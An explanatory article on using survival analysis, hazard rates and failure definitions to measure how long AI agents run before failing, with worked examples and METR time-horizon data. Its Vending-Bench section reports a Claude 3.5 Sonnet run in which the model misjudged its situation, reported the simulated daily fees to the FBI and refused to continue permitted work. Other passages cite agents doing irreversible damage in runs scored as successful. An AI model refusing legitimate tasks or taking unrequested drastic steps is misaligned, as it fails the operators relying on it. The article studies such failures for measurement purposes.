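# Survival analysis and time-to-failure metrics for long-running AI agents

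## Hazard rates, survival curves and agent runs

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for a particular event to happen, such as a patient relapsing or a light bulb burning out. Engineers call much the same work reliability analysis. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, the methods began with nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives. Researchers have recently applied them to AI agents, which people now leave to work alone for long stretches and which sometimes fail partway through.

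An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, called the scaffold. The model by itself only produces text. The scaffold gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. It passes instructions to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, such as running a command or editing a file, and returns the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, though Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports much confusion in the field over both terms. The same model may fail at a different rate in a different scaffold, so a failure rate applies to the model and scaffold together.

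A step is one cycle in which the model acts and sees the result. The model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next action, usually including the instructions and a record of earlier steps. A run is one continuous execution of an agent from its start to success, failure or a cut-off. The research organisation METR launches six separate runs for every task in its test suite, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run goes on for many steps, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text processed.

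### Why one success rate is not enough

Most published figures on agents are success rates, which don't show when failures occur. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the jobs that take it an hour, and its operator wants to leave it unattended for a weekend. If the failures all came in the first five minutes, from a missing password or a misread instruction, a run that gets past them may keep working for days. If they came in the last five minutes, after small errors had built up, the second hour could be much worse than the first. NIST draws the same distinction for manufactured goods, calling quality at the time of sale a "snapshot" and reliability a "motion picture" of the days that follow.

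The time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do, is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This means the agent had an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person nearly five hours. It does not mean the agent could work alone for that long, and agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

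A 50% chance of success is also too low to leave an agent unattended. According to the METR note, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and current benchmarks cannot measure a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

### The survival function and the hazard rate

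Write T for the age at which a run fails, age meaning how far the run has gone. Days will do as the clock for now. The survival function is the probability that a run has not failed by age t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

The survival curve S(t) starts at 1 and never rises. Its complement, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the share of runs that have failed by age t. The slope of F, written f(t), is the rate at which runs fail at age t, as a share of all runs started.

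An operator with a three-day-old run on the screen has little use for that last quantity, because it counts runs that died on the first day. The hazard rate leaves them out. It is the rate of failure at age t among the runs that have survived to t:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

NIST compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer reading, which may be 45 miles per hour at one instant and different the next. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate per unit of time rather than a probability. With a constant hazard of 2 per day, runs last half a day on average.

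Adding the hazard up from the start to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), the integral of h from 0 to t. In a very short interval dt a fraction h(t)dt of the surviving runs fails, so the survivors shrink by a factor of 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying all those factors together, from the start of the run to age t, gives

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

and, going the other way, h(t) is the downward slope of the logarithm of S(t). As IEEE's *Hazard Function* points out, anyone who knows the hazard at every age can therefore recover the whole distribution of failure times.

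The median and mean time to failure each summarize the survival curve in a single number. The median is the age at which S(t) = 1/2, or equivalently H(t) = ln 2, about 0.693. The mean is the area under the curve from zero to infinity.

### A hundred runs counted by hand

Suppose an operator starts 100 runs at the same moment and counts the failures at the end of each day. The numbers are invented.

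| Day | Running at start of day | Failing that day | Hazard (share of those running) | S at end of day | H at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 75 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 51 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 46 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

The hazard for day 3 is the day's 9 failures divided by the 60 runs still going at the start of the day, or 0.15. Survival at the end of day 3 is 51 out of 100, which equals the product of the daily survival probabilities (0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.51). NIST estimates a product's monthly hazard in the same way, dividing the failures in a month by the number of units still working when it began. Dividing that result by the 720 hours in the month gives an hourly rate.

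The last column rises by slightly more than the daily shares because the failure rate acts on fewer runs as the day goes on. If a quarter of the runs fail in a day, for example, the constant rate that would produce this is −ln(0.75), or about 0.29 per day. The two figures are nearly equal when the shares are small.

The median falls early on day 4, when S drops below 0.5 and H rises above 0.693. The mean depends heavily on how long the 42 runs still going when the count stops would last, which the table doesn't show (statisticians call this right-censoring). If all of them failed at the end of day 5, the mean would be about three days. If they went on for another thirty days on average, it would be nearly sixteen. This is a good reason to distrust a mean time to failure from a short trial.

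The most useful number for the operator, which the table omits, is the chance that a run of age t lasts a further time u. This is S(t + u) / S(t). A new run has a 60% chance of surviving its first two days, while a run that has survived three days has an 82% chance (42/51) of surviving the next two. On these figures, the operator should worry most about new runs, and restarting a healthy three-day-old run as a precaution would increase the risk of failure over the next two days.

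### Falling, flat and rising hazards

The hazard in the table falls with age. The same happens with new household appliances in their first weeks. One with a bad solder joint fails almost at once, and those still working after a few months are mostly sound. IEEE's *Failure Rate* attributes the decline to weak units leaving the population, which can happen without any single appliance improving. Likewise, when runs differ in difficulty, a falling hazard doesn't show that any single run becomes less likely to fail as it continues.

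With a constant hazard rate, the risk of failure does not change with age. Adams (2017) illustrates this in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA guide, with the hundred-year flood, which has a constant rate of one per hundred years. The chance of at least one flood in a given decade is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%, and it is still 9.5% after fifty years without a flood.

A rising hazard means that the risk of failure increases with age, as it does when tyres wear thin or metal corrodes. NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump that runs for 800 hours a year and has a rising hazard. By NIST's formula, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. The same formula gives a failure rate of roughly 3% in the first year, and of nearly 10% in the fifth year among pumps that survived the first four.

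The survival curve S(t) falls whether the hazard rate is rising, constant or falling, because failed runs stay failed. A falling curve therefore does not show that the risk is increasing, though people often read it that way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) gives the example of an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance with Tuesday's. Its chance of completing both days' work is only 25%, half its chance of completing Monday's, even though it is no more likely to fail on Tuesday than on Monday.

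Counting failures can mislead in the opposite direction. If 100 runs start with a flat hazard of one in five per day, about 20 fail on the first day, 16 on the second and 13 on the third. The daily count drops only because fewer runs are left to fail. The hazard is how steeply the survival curve drops relative to its height. On a logarithmic vertical axis, a flat hazard gives a straight line, a falling hazard gives a line that levels out, and a rising hazard gives a line that gets steeper.

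### Three formulas for the survival curve

A table of daily counts covers only the days observed. Analysts fit a formula to extrapolate beyond those days or to smooth out noise, and three formulas recur in work on agents.

| Curve | Survival function S(t) | Hazard rate h(t) | Shape of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ | flat |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/s)^k) | (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1) | falls if k < 1, flat if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
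| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/m)^β) | (β/m)(t/m)^(β−1) / (1 + (t/m)^β) | falls if β ≤ 1, rises and then falls if β > 1 |

The exponential curve has one parameter, the hazard λ. The mean time to failure is 1/λ and the median is ln 2/λ. The median is also the half-life, the time in which half of the surviving runs fail, however long they have already run. No other continuous curve has this property. Radioactive decay is the standard example.

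The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, k, to the exponential curve, which is the case k = 1. The fuel pump above has k = 1.5. The scale s is the age by which about 63% of runs have failed, whatever the value of k. Symbols vary between sources. NIST writes γ for the shape, other authors write κ or β, and some software uses α for the shape and β for the scale.

In the log-logistic curve, m is the median and β is the shape parameter. For any β, the hazard falls at ages well beyond m. METR in effect fits this curve when it fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length.

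### Which shape agents have

Researchers have not agreed on how an AI agent's hazard rate changes during a task. Ord proposed in 2025 that it was roughly constant, but by February 2026 he argued in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it falls. Zhao (2026) then showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates plotted against task length, the data behind both views, cannot by themselves rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

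The disagreement has large practical consequences. Suppose an operator has watched many runs for one day, half of them failed, and the next job will take a week. Three Weibull curves that all fit this observation give very different forecasts. With k = 0.5, about 16% of runs survive the week. With k = 1 the figure is 0.8%, and with k = 1.5 it is less than one in 300,000. More observations within the first day would narrow the choice only if the hazard follows the same formula afterwards, which first-day data cannot test.

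Curves that agree well over the observed range can diverge outside it. Ord notes that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, yet the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve. That difference concerns tasks far shorter than the 50% horizon. Reliable data are also lacking for very long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has marked its measurements above 16 hours of human working time as unreliable with its current tasks.

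## What counts as a failure in an ongoing role

When an agent has a bounded task, such as fixing a bug, a final check shows whether it failed, but there is no such check for an ongoing job like running a shop. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) calls such jobs continuing tasks, as opposed to episodic tasks, which end once the agent reaches a goal. For a continuing task, the analyst has to choose a failure event, which is the observable event that counts as the agent's breakdown. Depending on that choice, the same run can be recorded as failing on the first day or never failing.

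### Possible failure events

The easiest failure to observe is one from which the agent cannot recover, such as bankruptcy, but benchmarks differ on when that occurs. EnterpriseArena, the simulated lending company in *Procedural Graphs* (2026), ends a run as soon as cash goes negative. E-Commerce Bench, in which an agent runs online stores for a simulated year, ends a run only after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn bank account. Fan and colleagues ran it 90 times with 18 models. The account went negative in 17 runs, but only 10 of them ended in bankruptcy, and one run with Claude Opus 4.6 survived fifteen scattered overdrafts. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the agent had enough revenue in another account to cover the gap but had not transferred it. Counting the first overdraft as the failure would have raised the failure rate from 11% to 19%, partly by treating late transfers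 as insolvency.

A bankruptcy criterion also misses agents that survive but do the job badly. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated company, several models reached the end with less than the $1 million they started with. Two models lasted the full 180 days of the supermarket simulation in *RetailBench* (2026), but the paper concludes that survival "does not imply effective retail operation".

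An analyst can instead date the failure at the agent's last useful act, such as its last sale. This catches an agent that sits idle with money in the bank. But nobody knows a sale was the last one until much later, so the definition needs a waiting period, and a run that ends during that period has no clear status.

Failure can also be defined as a score crossing a threshold, or staying beyond it for a set time. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) defines a "meltdown onset point" using the entropy of an agent's tool calls over a sliding window of five steps. Entropy is high when the calls are spread over many tools. The meltdown begins at the first step where entropy exceeds one threshold and has risen by more than a second. Khanal and colleagues set both thresholds to match runs they had labelled by hand. The measure misses agents that call the same tool over and over, because their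 entropy is zero, even though the paper lists such loops among the signs of a meltdown.

The first serious error is a poor definition of failure if the agent can still correct it. In *Failure as a Process*, a large study of coding agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the one in each run that caused the failure.

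An agent can break rules in a run that passes its final check. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that the agent did irreversible damage in 3 to 14 of the runs that counted as solved. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a language model to check each run against constraints written beforehand, such as not exposing personal data. They weight violations by severity but keep them out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare catastrophes. For the same reason, severe violations should have a separate survival curve.

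Finally, a person stepping in can count as the failure event. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have to report "disengagements", in which a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 disengagements and warn that they measure danger imperfectly, because hazardous driving goes uncounted when nobody takes over. The paper also counts it as a success when an AI system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the decision to a person. A definition based on human intervention therefore has to separate handovers the agent asked for from takeovers after something went wrong.

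### One run of Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, February 2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested, but one of the runs still illustrates well how much it matters which event counts as the failure.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 fee each day. It emails suppliers, orders stock and instructs a sub-agent that fills the machine and sets the prices. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next day. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten consecutive days. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

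The shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so the sub-agent had nothing to put in the machine. It also misread the ending rule as ten days without sales. At message 245, it sent a notice that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, and at message 359 the model wrote to the FBI to report the charges as a cybercrime. By message 391, the model was refusing to continue. The log ends with an empty reply at message 1,076.

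| Failure event | Failure time in this run |
|---|---|
| Ten days of unpaid fees (bankruptcy) | None; right-censored at about day 18 |
| Last sale | Day 0, because the agent never sold anything |
| Net worth below the starting $500 | The first daily fee |
| Net worth falling for ten days in a row | The tenth daily fee |
| Agent announces that the business is closing | Message 245 |
| Agent refuses to continue | Message 391 |

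At message 411 the model reported losses of $24 and a remaining balance of $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Under the bankruptcy definition, this run therefore counts as surviving. A higher message limit would not have changed that, because under the published rules simulated time advances only when the agent calls a tool, so an agent that has stopped calling tools never runs out of money. The worst run with OpenAI's o3-mini had a similar problem, because the model typed its tool calls in the wrong format for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. E-Commerce Bench avoids this problem by ending a run after three turns without a tool call.

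Even the word "bankrupt" needs a definition. Backlund and Petersson write that every model went bankrupt in some runs, yet Sonnet's lowest final net worth was $476. Either Sonnet's bankrupt runs held at least that much in unsold stock or uncollected cash, or "bankrupt" has a looser meaning in that statement than in the rule for ending a run.

### Dating the event

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a possible cause, from an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure, which is a breach of what the system was supposed to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to failed runs of multi-agent systems and finds that the three can occur far apart in a run. In 88 runs from one public collection, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67%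 of the run. A language model annotated the runs. The paper has no human agreement figures for these annotations, although the model's timings fell within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the runs.

Zhao and colleagues labeled three points in each of 1,184 failed coding runs, and two people checked every label. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, recovery was no longer possible by about step 12, and an outward sign of trouble had appeared by about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23.

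Qi and colleagues, however, found most critical errors in the middle or later part of runs in their customer-service and coding tasks, where agents first spend many steps gathering information.

For an operator, the date of the first outward sign is usually the most practical failure date, because no one could have stepped in earlier. The date of the decisive error is more useful for finding out what went wrong, but analysts can identify it only in hindsight, because an error is decisive only if the agent never repairs it. If a run is cut off three steps after an error, no one can tell whether it had already failed, and an analyst who counts it as failed will overstate the hazard near the cut-off.

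### How a judge's mistakes change the hazard

A person or another model has to judge whether a run has failed, unless a program can check for the failure directly, for example by reading a bank balance. Errors in these judgments can distort how the hazard rate changes over time as well as its overall level.

False alarms raise the measured hazard. If the true hazard is h per check and the judge wrongly fails a healthy run with probability a at each check, the measured hazard is h + a − ah, or roughly h + a when both are small. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of runs, it wrongly flagged 2–3% of those from successful runs. At 2% per daily check, with independent mistakes, a judge would fail 45% of healthy runs within thirty days.

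Late detection makes a flat hazard look like a rising one, which an analyst could easily mistake for agents wearing out. Suppose agents fail at a constant rate of 0.10 per day and the judge takes two days on average to detect a failure, with the same chance of detecting it at every moment. The measured hazard starts at zero, reaches about 0.04 after one day and 0.09 after five, and then levels off near 0.10.

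Failures that the judge never detects have the opposite effect. With the same true hazard, a judge that catches 70% of failures immediately and never catches the rest will measure 0.07 per day at the start and less than 0.05 by day 10. The measured rate falls because the broken runs the judge missed are still counted as healthy. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the monitor detected at most 28.8% of the cases in which a run was already beyond recovery, so misses on this scale are realistic.

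Judges also misidentify when a run failed, more often in longer runs. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to name the step that caused each failure. Their average accuracy was between 20% and 31% across several benchmarks, and between 7% and 17% on coding runs of about 120 steps. People agreed with one another much better, but their agreement also fell, from a kappa of 0.91 on runs of about 29 steps to 0.67 on the long coding runs (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). An analyst who checks a judge only on short runs will probably overestimate its accuracy on long ones.

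### Competing causes of failure

Some runs end for reasons that have little to do with the agent's competence. Wang and colleagues read logs from one part of a public benchmark and found that in 26 of its 58 runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. They recommend reporting such runs separately from agent errors.

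Statisticians treat this as a problem of competing risks. The cause-specific hazard h_k(t) is the rate of failure from cause k at age t, among runs that have not yet failed from any cause. As *Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* sets out, the survival function depends on all the causes together:

h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … and S(t) = exp(−(H₁(t) + H₂(t) + …))

where H_k is the cumulative hazard for cause k. The share of all runs that fail from cause k by age t, called the cumulative incidence, is the integral of h_k(u)S(u) from 0 to t. The factor S(u) is there because a run can fail from cause k at age u only if nothing else has ended it first.

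Suppose that agent errors end runs at a constant rate of 0.10 per day and provider crashes at 0.20 per day. After five days, agent errors have ended 26% of runs, crashes have ended 52%, and 22% survive, since exp(−1.5) is 0.22. Treating the crashes as right-censored and using only the agent's hazard gives a failure share of 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%, which is a different quantity from the 26%. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality*, which deals with diabetes patients who may die before their kidneys fail, explains that such a figure describes a hypothetical world without the other risks.

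The 39% figure would hold in that world only if removing the crashes left the agent's own hazard unchanged. This is doubtful when the causes are linked. For instance, an agent stuck in a loop sends more requests and so has more chances to trip a filter. Dropping crashed runs from the data altogether raises the same question. Zhao and colleagues dropped 1,197 of a possible 5,040 runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mainly due to infrastructure problems. That is reasonable in a study of agent behaviour, but an operator needs the hazard from all causes.

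### Fixing the definition in advance

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The failure definition should cover unacceptable conduct, such as unauthorised actions, as well as wrong results. The envelope is the set of conditions under which the claim holds, including the intended users, kinds of input, tools and expected attacks. The evidence comes from testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and it expires when the system or its conditions change materially.

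Each part is needed to interpret a failure rate. A rate of 0.1 failures per day means little to a reader who doesn't know what counted as a failure, and a rate measured with honest suppliers may not hold with fraudulent ones. The evidence also has to include exposure, the amount of operation during which failures could have occurred. In the California data, Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox (224 versus 58) but a lower rate per thousand miles (0.083 versus 0.593).

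They propose counting a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. This is hard to apply to a survival curve because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. It is safer to count events that leave a trace in the log, such as a payment or a deleted file.

Pre-registration means writing down the definition of failure before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering event from a list like the one for the vending machine. The definition can be short for a brief exercise. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), the event is the first step at which an agent makes a "claim", which ends its part in the episode. An agent that has made no claim by step 20 is right-censored there. An ongoing role needs a more detailed definition, as in this example for a vending-machine agent.

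| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and envelope | Model version, scaffold, tools and permissions; $500 start, $2 daily fee, honest suppliers |
| Event | Ten consecutive days without a sale, or 50 consecutive messages without a tool call |
| Date | The day and message at which the run first meets either condition |
| Later recovery | Does not cancel the event; the log records it separately |
| Judge | A program that reads the sales and tool logs; two people check a sample of runs at several ages |
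| Causes | Agent error, provider or scaffold crash, simulator fault, with written rules for telling them apart |
| Right-censoring | Runs that reach day 365 or the message limit without the event |
| Exposure | Simulated days, messages and tool calls for every run, including those that never fail |
| Alternative definitions | The same analysis with waiting periods of five and twenty days |

The ten-day wait is a judgment call, and it affects the curve. No run can meet that condition before day 10, so the hazard from lost sales is zero until then, however badly the agent performs. The analyses with shorter and longer waits can reveal such effects. If the hazard starts to climb on day 5 in one analysis and on day 20 in the other, the climb is caused by the definition rather than the agent's behavior.

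## Which clock to measure a run by

A hazard is a failure rate per unit, such as an hour or a step, and both its size and its shape depend on the unit. The same runs can have a hazard that rises when measured per hour but stays flat when measured per step.

### Changing the clock

Let t be a run's age in hours and g(t) the number of steps it has taken by then. A run that has survived to hour t has also survived to step g(t), because these are the same moment. The survival functions on the two clocks must therefore agree there, and so must the cumulative hazards:

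H_hours(t) = H_steps(g(t))

The hazard is the slope of the cumulative hazard, so differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives

h_hours(t) = h_steps(g(t)) × g′(t)

Here g′(t) is the pace of the run, in steps per hour. The risk per hour is the risk per step multiplied by the steps per hour. The same rule holds for any two clocks that advance together.

Suppose every step carries a 0.001 risk of failure. The agent starts at 20 steps per hour because it must wait for software to install, and its pace rises by 10 steps per hour every hour. After t hours, it has taken g(t) = 20t + 5t² steps.

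| Hour | Steps so far | Steps per hour | Risk per step | Risk per hour | Runs surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 4 | 160 | 60 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 85% |
| 8 | 480 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 62% |

The risk of failure per hour grows fivefold, even though the risk per step stays constant. Someone who recorded only hours could easily conclude that the agent was wearing out.

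If the number of steps an agent has taken after t hours is proportional to t^a, a Weibull curve with shape k in steps has shape ka in hours. A flat hazard per step then becomes a falling hazard per hour if the agent slows down (a below 1) and a rising one if it speeds up (a above 1). An analyst can make any hazard flat by using the cumulative hazard as the clock, so a flat hazard on some clock is only weak evidence that this clock drives the failures.

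The conversion applies only to runs that go at the same pace. If half the runs take 20 steps per hour and half take 100, all with a failure risk of 0.001 per step, the overall hazard starts at 0.06 per hour and falls to about 0.03 after a day. The fast runs fail sooner, which leaves mostly slow ones.

### Six possible clocks

| Clock | What it tracks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Decisions the model makes | One step may read a file and another may write a whole program |
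| Tool calls | Actions on the outside world | Stops when the agent only writes text; may leave out calls by sub-agents |
| Tokens (the word fragments models read and write) | Text processed, and so cost | Counts the same text again each time the model rereads it |
| Simulated days | Events in a simulated world, such as fees and deliveries | The agent may control how fast the days pass |
| Wall-clock time | Outages, expiring passwords, hours without supervision | Changes with server speed and waiting |
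| Human working time | The size and difficulty of a whole task | Depends on who was timed, and does not show how far a run has got |

Most runs of Vending-Bench, a vending-machine simulation, used about 25 million tokens in 5 to 10 real hours, according to Backlund and Petersson. Much of that total was probably the same text read again, because each call sent the model up to 30,000 tokens of history.

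Simulated days have a worse problem in Vending-Bench, where the agent's tool use moves the clock, so an idle agent can accumulate days with little effort. An agent that only skipped to the next day could pay the $2 daily fee for 250 days from its starting $500, and the simulation would declare it bankrupt ten days later. The longest-lasting model that Backlund and Petersson tested, o3-mini, reached day 222.

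The pace also varied widely between runs. The shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, which ended when the model refused to continue, used 1,076 messages in about 18 days, or 60 a day. The o3-mini run lasted 222 days with a limit of 2,000 messages, so it averaged at most about nine a day. A constant risk of 0.001 per message would be 0.06 per day in the Sonnet run and at most about 0.009 in the o3-mini run. Every model's daily tool use also dropped markedly after about day 120 of a run. That drop alone would lower the risk per day even if the risk per message stayed constant.

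Measuring runs in days also gives an odd comparison with people. The one human tester reached day 67 in a five-hour session and was still making sales when it ended. Three models averaged more than 67 days before their sales stopped.

### How METR measures human working time

The time horizon uses a different clock, measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a few seconds, and the longest are software and machine-learning projects that take eight hours or more.

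METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the longer tasks. They worked in the same environment as the agents, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks at which nobody had succeeded under the proper conditions.

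Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks have a graded score, and on those a run counted as a success only if it reached a threshold based on human performance. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to the log-logistic formula with task length in place of run age:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and the median h is the 50% time horizon. Each agent has its own h and β. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, which gives a horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its β was close to 1.

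Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. METR warns that improving on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because fitting the new successes flattens the whole curve.

The human times also need survival analysis. If a person gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours, so the attempt is a right-censored observation. METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

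Who is timed also matters. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems from METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. METR's horizons are therefore closer to the working time of a capable newcomer than to that of an experienced employee.

If every recorded time is wrong by the same factor, the hazard per human hour is off by a constant factor but keeps its shape. If the relative error grows with task length, the shape changes too. For example, if the estimates for long tasks are too short, failures will seem to accumulate faster than they really do as tasks get longer.

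### The January 2026 revision and the latest horizons

Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, which left too few hard tasks for newer models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method and enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of these tasks and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

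The gaps are concentrated where current models are tested. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes that long tasks are scarcer and more often have guessed times. She put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on its capabilities.

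On 20 November 2026, METR published measurements from a new suite of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about one human work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure depends heavily on guesses about how fast people would work.

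Even well-measured human time is an uneven scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate difficulty to the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

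### What a horizon does not measure

A time horizon differs from how long an agent can work unattended, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. According to METR, agents are usually faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, and their speed varies with the scaffold and the company running the model.

A horizon also gives little information about how an agent will handle a long string of separate jobs. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much ongoing work, such as restocking a vending machine, is closer to this than to a single month-long project. An agent with a five-hour horizon might do such work for weeks or fail on the second day.

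Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR, in its note on the measure's limits, puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents given research by OpenAI's staff have a 46% success rate on tasks that take a human two to four hours, far below what a horizon of a work week would suggest.

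Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds METR-based estimates 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times higher than Google's. But Naam got those estimates by converting scores on a different capability index into METR horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

### Human time as a count of subtasks

Human time predicts an AI's success even though the AI works at a different speed, possibly because human time reflects the number of subtasks. A task that takes a person longer usually contains more things to know or work out, and the agent has to get through all of them.

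If an agent completes each subtask with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of completing n of them is q^n. With q = 0.98, this falls to one half at about 34 subtasks. If a person needs ten minutes for each, the agent's 50% horizon is about 5 hours 40 minutes of human working time, however long the agent takes.

The assumption of equal, independent subtasks is too simple. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would give the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many failures must therefore come from particular subtasks that the agent cannot do, and rerunning those tasks would not help.

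Some difficulties also don't grow with the length of the task. An agent has to understand the instructions whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours, so short tasks could look riskier per minute than long ones.

### Choosing a clock

The clock should match the suspected cause of failure. Steps are the natural choice if an agent fails through mistakes in single decisions. If the cause is a crowded context, the number of tokens currently in the context window is more useful than the total processed. Wall-clock time suits failures caused by expiring passwords and server outages, and simulated days suit those caused by late deliveries in a simulation. Human working time is useful for comparing tasks before a run starts, but it can't be measured from a run in progress.

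Operators should log exposure on several clocks because the cause of failure is often unknown at the start. At each step, the log can record the real time, the simulated date, tool calls (including those made by sub-agents), and separate counts of new and reread tokens. It should also show whether the agent was working or waiting.

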